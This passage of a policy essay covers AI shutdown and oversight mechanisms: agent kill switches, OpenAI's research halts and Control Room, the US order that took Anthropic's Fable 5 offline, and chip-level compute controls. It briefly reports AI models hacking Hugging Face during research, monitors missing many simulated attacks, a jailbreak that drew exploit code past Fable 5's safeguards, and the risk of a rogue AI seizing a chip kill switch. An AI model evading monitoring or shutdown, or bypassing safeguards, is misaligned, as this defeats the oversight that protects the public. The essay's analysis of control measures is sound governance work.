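None of these stops an open-weight model that someone is running on their own machines.

The times in the table start when the order to switch off is given, so a fast shutdown is of little use if nobody notices that something is wrong. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten of their trials, and the monitoring caught only eight attacks every time. The model is now several versions old.

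### An off switch for one agent

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch to businesses that run AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using other software. MuleSoft says that on most platforms, the only way to stop a misbehaving agent is to shut down the system it runs on, which also stops every healthy agent there. Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a company's whole account. An administrator can later restore the agent to its previous state.

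MuleSoft argues that people hesitate to use an emergency switch when they aren't sure there is an emergency. If they can undo a mistaken shutdown in seconds, they risk little by acting on a suspicion. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the agent wasn't doing anything urgent at the time.

MuleSoft's instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe how software flags suspicious behaviour, such as leaking personal data, and an administrator with the right permissions decides whether to quarantine the agent. A log records who acted and when. In its announcement, MuleSoft promises to block the agent at every gateway between it and the models it uses, but the customer must first install the blocking switch on each gateway.

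This kind of switch offers little leverage over anyone else, because the business that stops the agent also bears most of the cost.

### Halting research at OpenAI

OpenAI paused its frontier models in some research runs right after its models hacked Hugging Face during internal research. The pause covered runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and the company then decided case by case which could resume. It later stopped one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

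OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for later alarms. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

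The rule is therefore to stop when in doubt. That suits research, where a needless pause wastes OpenAI's time and money but does little harm to outsiders. If OpenAI applied the same rule to a public model, millions of customers could lose access because a few employees couldn't settle a question in half an hour.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described the system that carries out the stop. According to OpenAI, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35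 seconds, which comes from stored copies of earlier permissions.

If both half-hours are used in full, a dangerous job could run for about an hour after the monitoring first detects it. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so an hour would have been fast enough to stop the job before the breach. It may be too slow for a model that hacks faster. By November the monitoring software could also pause some jobs without waiting for a person, and OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

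If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs lose permission to run until it is working again. This prevents a model or an employee from avoiding shutdown by disabling Control Room, but it also means a fault there can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Such a fault wouldn't interrupt ChatGPT, because OpenAI has separate ways to shut down its public services.

The monitoring isn't cheap. OpenAI estimated in August that it used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched.

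### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

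A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

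CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A payment card or internet address may suggest where someone is, but it doesn't show their nationality. Anthropic could therefore comply at once only by disabling the models for everyone.

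Even checking every account holder's passport might not have been enough. Many businesses build Claude into their own software, so one account may carry requests from thousands of employees and customers whom Anthropic never deals with. Under US export law, giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could break the rules if its systems automatically passed on a foreign employee's request.

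*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Officials may not have foreseen that their order would lead to a shutdown for everyone, but if those requests came before the order, that result was close to what they had wanted.

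### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department.

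Anthropic objected first to the evidence. The letter gave no details of the concern, and the company said officials had described the problem only verbally. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that finding is correct, the order removed a tool that attackers could easily replace.

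Anthropic also objected to the standard for recalling a model. If one narrow jailbreak were enough, it argued, the same reasoning would stop nearly all new releases by every leading company. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it relies on making them narrow or hard to find and on catching the people who use them.

Officials had a better case than the Amazon report alone suggests. Fable 5's classifiers are the main barrier between the public and an exceptionally strong hacking model. A bypass found within days of release could be an early sign of a worse one, and officials might reasonably not want to wait for it. They also had to decide before Anthropic had finished its comparison with other models, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

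The order fitted this concern poorly, however. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The order also covered Mythos 5, even though its approved users had no need to get past the cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic had already lifted for them. Export controls probably appealed to officials because they were available and quick, even though nationality had little to do with the flaw.

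### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. Fable 5 stayed off, so for several days a chosen group could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public couldn't use the safer one. This makes sense if the aim was to help defenders first. Glasswing's foreign partners may have had just as much to defend, but they were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

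The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In a letter reported by the Financial Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models.

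Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers who had lost the model for 18 days got back a slightly less useful version.

Anthropic also made broader promises to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
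- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and reports on malicious users before publication
- dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Some of these promises continued work Anthropic was already doing, and it doesn't say which ones officials asked for. Warnings about jailbreaks clearly address the problem that led to the order, but computing power for government research is much less related to it. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That could mean only that the model was secure, but alignment with US interests is a much broader test than whether a jailbreak had been fixed.

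The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials a better basis for action than alarm, although the companies writing it have a commercial interest in low scores.

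### The prosecutor's email

A similar question about accounts had arisen a year earlier, in a dispute over the email of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), whom President Trump had sanctioned. On 15 May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked, according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025).

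In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It said it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but didn't say who disconnected him. Both claims could be true if Khan lost his account while everyone else at the court kept theirs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June but wouldn't discuss the circumstances, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

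In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs more firmly that the decision had been the court's, "not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs, said that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result. Milward replied, "We did", then added that the ICC could switch its own users on and off.

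Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The Register's summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* links the apology to the claim that the court had turned off the email. Briefly reports that Microsoft still says the court made the decisions about user access. It remains unclear who disconnected Khan, but nobody disputes that he lost his account because of the sanctions.

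By June 2025, Microsoft's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so its customers should decide which of their employees may use it. Microsoft would then not have to close accounts itself. This would protect someone in Khan's position less, because his employer would have to choose between cutting him off and risking trouble with the United States.

### Emergency brake or bargaining tool

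Some emergencies leave no time for a hearing. If a jailbreak gave thousands of people access to Mythos's hacking capabilities, they could do serious damage before a hearing was over. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

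Before the June order, TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* asked several AI and legal specialists who should hold a shutdown power. Ryoji Morii, who runs the company Insynergy, said that a power held by too few people invites political or commercial abuse, while one spread among too many is useless in an emergency. Mike Litvinenko, a company founder, wanted it held by a public body with technical skill, a clear standard of evidence and oversight by the courts.

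Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer, told TechRound that no government had the legal power to halt a frontier AI system in use. The Commerce Department soon came close to halting one, using a law that wasn't written for that purpose and that leaves courts little room to review the department's orders.

The danger of leverage comes mostly from how a shutdown ends. Anthropic turned its models off in an evening, but it took 18 days to get permission to turn Fable back on, and it was negotiating with the same officials who could give that permission. The company lost money and customers' trust with each further day, so it had a reason to promise more than the original problem required. This pressure could work even if officials hadn't planned it.

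The ability to switch off a model quickly need not give its holder this much power. For example, an emergency order could take effect immediately but lapse after a few days unless officials renewed it with written evidence.

### What dependence does to a user

When Fable 5 was suspended, a customer who used it to draft emails could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and hardly notice. A business that had built the model into its sales system or programming tools had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every connection that might call the suspended models, including those that automatically adopt the newest version. Before switching to another model, companies also had to check their promises to clients, their rules on data and any legal requirement to test the replacement.

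Anthropic could at least argue with the Commerce Department about the order, but few customers could do anything about it. A hospital in Spain that relied on Fable could only wait, even though it had broken no rule.

The possibility of losing access can change how people behave even if access is never cut off. A foreign government that runs its public services on American software has a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington, and the reason grows stronger as it moves more services onto that software. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that parts of Britain's public and private sectors now depend on cloud services run from data centres in Virginia, and asked how to reduce the risk that the United States would exploit this. Milward answered that technology is among America's greatest exports and that cutting off an ally would make little sense. Byrne pointed out that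 the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland. He added that the White House preferred to use tariffs for now but might suspend cloud services in the future.

Milward's commercial argument has some force, since a company that willingly cut off its customers would soon have none. But it covers only what Microsoft would do voluntarily. Another MP, Charlie Maynard, said the US government has more leverage over Microsoft than anyone else does. Anthropic didn't want to lose its customers either, but in June 2026 it disabled the models within hours.

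Microsoft also offers to defend its government customers in American courts and to build more data centres in Britain. A British data centre protects against some failures, but not against an order to the American company that runs it. A version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected for a time is more useful against such an order, because it gives the customer a chance to move its work elsewhere.

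Leaving a provider is the surest protection, and the most expensive. The ICC chose to leave Microsoft in October 2025 (University of Reading, *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech*, 2025). For AI models, the nearest equivalent is to keep an open-weight model ready on one's own computers. It would probably be some months behind the best closed models and would need maintenance staff, whom a large bank can afford more easily than a regional hospital can.

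## Controls on chips and cloud computing

A customer who keeps an open-weight model as a backup no longer depends on the company that trained it, but still needs chips to run it. Governments and companies can therefore also control access to AI by controlling access to chips. Researchers call the computing power that chips provide *compute*.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. They pointed to four properties:

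- It is *detectable*. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is *excludable*. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, and nobody can copy one the way they copy a file.
- It is *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second.
- Few firms make it. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that TSMC relied on.

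These market shares come from the early 2020s. Sastry and colleagues also estimated that about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres, so a government could control these chips without restricting those in phones or laptops.

Only the first two controls in this table are in force.

| Control | Where it takes effect | Who decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
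| Export licence | The sale or shipment | US Commerce Department | In force |
| Cloud customer checks | The customer's account | The provider, partly under export rules | In use, and stricter since November |
| Compulsory location checks | A report on where the chip is | Commerce Department | A bill in Congress |
| Operating licence | The chip | Whoever signs the permits | A proposal that uses some existing parts |
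| FlexHEG | The chip | Whoever sets its rules | A design on paper |

### What the case for controlling compute warned about

Sastry and colleagues called compute governance "a double-edged sword" that could help entrench authoritarian regimes. They warned that reports on what customers compute could expose private information and trade secrets, and that companies might try to use the state's control over chips for their own ends. They worried most about an off switch built into chips. Criminals, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could seize it to disable computers that other people depend on. They thought such a switch might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

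They suggested exempting consumer hardware, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and reserving these controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. They also wanted public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules but might benefit if the rules kept smaller rivals out.

Controlling compute also becomes less effective as the amount needed for a given result falls, and some dangerous models may never need much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth as much compute to train as GPT-4. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Researchers needed only $200 and one graphics processor to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public.

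Limits on compute are better at slowing the development of new frontier models than at containing existing ones. Export controls aim mainly to slow development.

### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a guide to the current rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the bureau has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

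The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Canada could buy chips fairly freely, countries under a US arms embargo could hardly buy them at all, and most other countries faced limits on what they could import. The rule also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

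Even favoured countries faced conditions. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, some buyers had to certify that they wouldn't transfer the chips or rent them to customers outside the favoured group. For very large shipments, they had to send that certification to the government first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, as that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Chip companies had protested, as had allied governments that disliked the tier the rule put them in. But the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster found that companies were unsure which parts still applied.

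In November 2026 the bureau formally withdrew most of it, including the category for model weights. The withdrawal doesn't settle whether the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

The same document introduced the current rules, which took effect on 19 November. The earlier controls restricted shipments of chips to China but did much less to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

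"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values:

990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but probably enough to run an existing one for a great many users. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres that work as one.

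Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also need a licence, because the bureau sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. So a Brazilian hospital group that wants its own AI servers needs the US government's permission, while an American cloud company building nearby may not. The exemption is defensible if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

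Export controls restrict companies by nationality, although governments are worried about what the companies will do. Sastry and colleagues thought this was largely unavoidable, because governments couldn't see how buyers used their chips after export. The controls therefore also restrict harmless users in the targeted countries, such as university laboratories.

The new rule also shows how quickly a gatekeeper can change the criterion. It took effect on publication, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau asserts that some of their earlier arrangements were already unlawful, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

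It isn't obvious who the gatekeeper is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A company that wants the rule changed may have to persuade officials other than those who process its application.

### Checking customers in the cloud

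Most AI developers rent chips instead of buying them, and outside China a few American companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres suitable for training large models. Cloud providers are therefore well placed to check who is using compute, much as banks check who is opening an account. These checks are usually called *know your customer*.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to draw up such checks for foreigners who rented enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a training run of that size would cost at least $100 million, so no individual or university laboratory would come close to the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

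The November 2026 rule indirectly brings back part of the idea. It regulates the supply of chips, but an operator can't tell whether its data centre needs a licence unless it knows where its large customers have their headquarters and who ultimately owns them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected far closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Morrison Foerster advised operators to review their customer checks promptly and to consider separating the compute that serves affected customers from the rest.

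A cloud provider already knows which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and how the customer connects them. It can often recognise a large training run from this information, without reading the customer's data. Ownership is harder to establish because a company can rent through a subsidiary or a friendly middleman, and a provider that asks few questions will learn little about who is behind the customer.

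A cloud provider can close a customer's account in the middle of a job, whereas a chip maker loses most of its influence once its chips have shipped. Sastry and colleagues suggested making access to very large amounts of compute conditional. For example, a developer might have to submit an independent audit of its model before a big launch, and the provider could restrict access if it saw signs of a violation.

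They didn't want providers to make these decisions alone, because a company that earns money from every customer has a reason to admit too many. Providers can also have a reason to admit too few, since they may face a penalty for serving a forbidden customer but lose only the sale when they turn away a legitimate one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own models, so some of their cloud customers are competitors. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that providers were using their control over access for political purposes, though they thought it might happen one day.

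A customer refused by one cloud provider can try another, which is better recourse than most people have when a model developer rejects them. This option helps only if the providers decide independently. If they all follow the same American rule, the customer can only use a non-American provider or its own chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Buying or smuggling chips lets people avoid a cloud provider's control. Border officials can't find smuggled AI chips by looking for radiation, as they can with uranium.

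FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites press reports that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The group says the Bureau of Industry and Security can't keep up, and it wants chips to have location verification to help the bureau enforce the controls.

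The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If a landmark in Singapore gets its answer in 4 milliseconds:

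maximum distance = 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

The chip could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia. It could not be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres.

A smuggler can't shorten the delay. Another computer placed beside the landmark wouldn't help, because it lacks the key and would have to forward the question to the real chip. To fake the chip's location, the smuggler would have to extract the key, so the chip has to resist physical attack.

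The test is less informative when a chip fails it. A slow answer may mean that the chip is in China or that the network is congested, and no answer may mean that the owner switched it off, so officials would still have to investigate. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could reduce the burden of complying with export controls, because owners could easily show that they still have their chips.

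### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In July, Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item on a senator's website, reported that the Senate planned to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other chip bills. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing it on 18 November and that observers expected the final text in December.

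The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, not all of which need signals from the chip. They include inspections at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timed messages to a landmark. The Commerce Department could approve others. Under the March version of the bill, the department would have up to a year after enactment to require one of them.

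Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day, so the visits would have to be unannounced or at very short notice.

A later amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would let the department require a report whenever a chip's security mechanism fails its check. Neither text would require the chip to stop working. The department would still gain some power over the owner, since it could use a failed check as a reason to refuse the next licence.

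The industry has given different answers on whether the requirements would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review, which broke the story, asked for confirmation.

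Both remarks could be true. It is fairly easy to make a chip report its location, but much harder to make the report reliable when the chip's owner is a smuggler who can tamper with it in a laboratory.

Nvidia already sells a similar tool for a different purpose. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor how their chips perform across data centres, and could indicate what country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because it is for customers' own use, a smuggler would presumably leave it off.

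### Chips that need a permit to run

A government could go beyond finding smuggled chips and require chips that stop working without permission. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It would put a *security module* in every advanced data-centre chip. This small protected circuit would block the chip if its software was out of date or if it lacked a valid *operating licence* where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew the licence periodically.

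A variant called *offline licensing* limits the amount of work instead of relying on a calendar, and the chip doesn't need a constant internet connection. It is a little like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The issuer writes a permit that names one chip and an amount of work, such as 720 hours at full speed, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the permit onto the chip. The security module checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer built in. A public key can confirm a signature but can't create one.
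3. The module confirms that the permit is for this chip and that nobody has used it before. Otherwise the owner could load the same permit forever.
4. The module counts down as the chip works. When the count reaches zero, it blocks the chip until the owner loads a new permit.

None of these steps needs exotic technology. CNAS noted that iPhones already use protected circuits to block unauthorised apps, that Google uses them to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, and that some commercial hardware already runs on operating licences. Nvidia's AI chips contained secure cryptographic modules by early 2024. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated how an Intel processor's security module could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a news report that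 CNAS (2024) reproduced. These examples do not show that a licensed AI chip would withstand a determined attacker who had physical possession of it.

Commercial security modules mostly protect owners against outsiders, but a chip that enforces an export licence has to resist its owner, who can take it apart at leisure. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. A cheaper first step is a chip on which tampering leaves permanent signs, though someone has to inspect it in person.

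Such chips would also take years to spread. Older chips would keep working without a permit, and a buyer who distrusted the scheme would have a reason to hoard them.

### Whoever signs the permits holds the switch

An operating licence that has to be renewed lets its issuer turn off a chip, even if nobody designed the licence for that purpose. The issuer can stop signing new permits without sending a command to the chip or entering the owner's building. When the last permit runs out, the chip stops working, and the electricity and data centre the owner may have paid for to run it become useless too.

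The more hours a permit covers, the less power its issuer has. With a 720-hour permit, an owner who has just renewed can run a chip nonstop for 30 days after the issuer turns hostile, which leaves time to complain, go to court or move the work elsewhere. With a 24-hour permit, the owner has one day. A regulator worried about a dangerous training run would want short permits, while a foreign hospital would want very long ones.

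CNAS would allow either the manufacturer or a regulator to renew the licence. Sastry and colleagues described an arrangement in which the regulator makes the decisions and the manufacturer runs the system. The regulator would formally be the gatekeeper, but the manufacturer could stop every chip by refusing or failing to carry out the regulator's instructions. Sastry and colleagues also noted that chip makers could use the system to enforce their own terms of service automatically, and those terms might have little to do with safety.

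Mistakes and theft matter as much as the issuer's intentions. If the issuer's computers failed for longer than the permits lasted, honest owners would lose the use of their chips along with everyone else. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue permits to smugglers, and the owners of legitimate chips might never notice.

Sastry and colleagues considered splitting control over very large training runs, so that one could start only if several parties signed. Unlocking American nuclear weapons similarly requires more than one authorised person. Splitting control makes it harder for one person to act alone, but it also gives each party a veto over what everyone else may build. How bad that trade-off is depends on how many parties hold keys and how many of them must sign.

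### FlexHEG and jointly agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, for countries that don't trust one another. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*. Everything going in or out of the chip would pass through this second processor.

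The guarantee processor could then confirm facts about the chip's work without revealing the rest. If two governments agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each could prove that it had complied while hiding its data, its methods and even the exact amount of compute it had used. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign convincing claims. It might also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

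The owners could use FlexHEG only for proof or also to enforce rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set those rules. The issuer of an ordinary operating licence can refuse to renew it for any reason. The main difference with FlexHEG is that the chip might block only what the parties had agreed to prohibit, and all of them could read the rule in advance because the design would be public.

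The design could even protect access. A country with a leading model could place it on sealed chips in another country, which would then have permanent, private use of the model but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards. A hospital abroad would be much less likely to lose access under this arrangement than with an ordinary account that the US government can order closed.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see agreements between states as the most distinctive use of these guarantees. Trust in the hardware is also hardest to establish between states. Every government can check a public design, but each also has to know that the factory followed it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to check this and found that none was sufficient alone.

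FlexHEG also leaves some power to shut chips down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so that owners can't avoid security fixes or new rules. Someone has to approve those updates, and if one government could withhold them, it could shut down everyone else's chips within three months, whatever the treaty allowed. The choice of who approves updates therefore matters as much as the rules.

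Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing at the same time, partly because it could reduce risks sooner.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under American export limits. A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its security. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

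A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued on the company's blog that chips shouldn't contain kill switches or backdoors, because anything that lets a government into a chip also gives hackers and hostile states something to attack. Hospitals, airports and power grids run on the same hardware. Reber rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a phone remotely, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. He also thought a compulsory switch would destroy foreign customers' trust in American technology.

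His main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each device's key so that it could listen in with legal permission. Researchers found flaws in the design, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it. Attackers have since used real wiretap systems against their owners.

CNAS had answered part of this argument in 2024. It argued that on-chip controls do not require secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, because buyers could know about an operating licence from the start and the chip could prove specific facts without revealing anything else. It also recommended paying outsiders to attack the hardware before anyone relied on it.

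This answers the complaint about secrecy well, but it is a weaker answer to Reber's point about creating a target, because a signing key is worth stealing even if everyone knows it exists. CNAS's estimate of up to four years of security work suggests that it took the problem seriously.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have an easier case to make, because a chip can report its location without containing a kill switch. An attacker who broke the reporting system might learn where some chips are or help a smuggler hide them, but couldn't use it to turn off a hospital's computers. Nvidia's objection to kill switches is therefore a poor argument against location checks, unless the checks are a first step towards something stronger. Foster's account, if accurate, also undermines the claim that location reporting is impractical.

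CNAS recommended building the security features into all the most powerful chips before they were needed, so that officials could respond quickly to new threats. Foreign buyers, whether in Beijing or Brasília, may reasonably be suspicious, because they would be installing hardware now and letting another government decide later how to use those features.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this dispute because it earns more if it can sell its chips widely and with few conditions. But China questioned the company over the possibility of a switch while the American bill was still a proposal. Chinese companies already had a reason to build chips without American parts, and each new control adds to it. If they succeed, the United States will lose much of the supply-chain concentration that makes these controls possible.

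## Police technology and the exemptions for the state

Rules on chips and models mainly limit companies, their customers and foreign buyers. Legislators and courts that restrict surveillance technology must also decide whether to restrict their own police. They often restrict the police only in part, so a rule that protects people from stalkers and prying companies can leave the government as the main holder of the capability.

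An exemption for the police can be reasonable because officers have to find wanted people and, unlike private buyers, they answer to courts and elected officials. But this argument depends on effective checks on how officers use the exemption.

### The Clearview settlement

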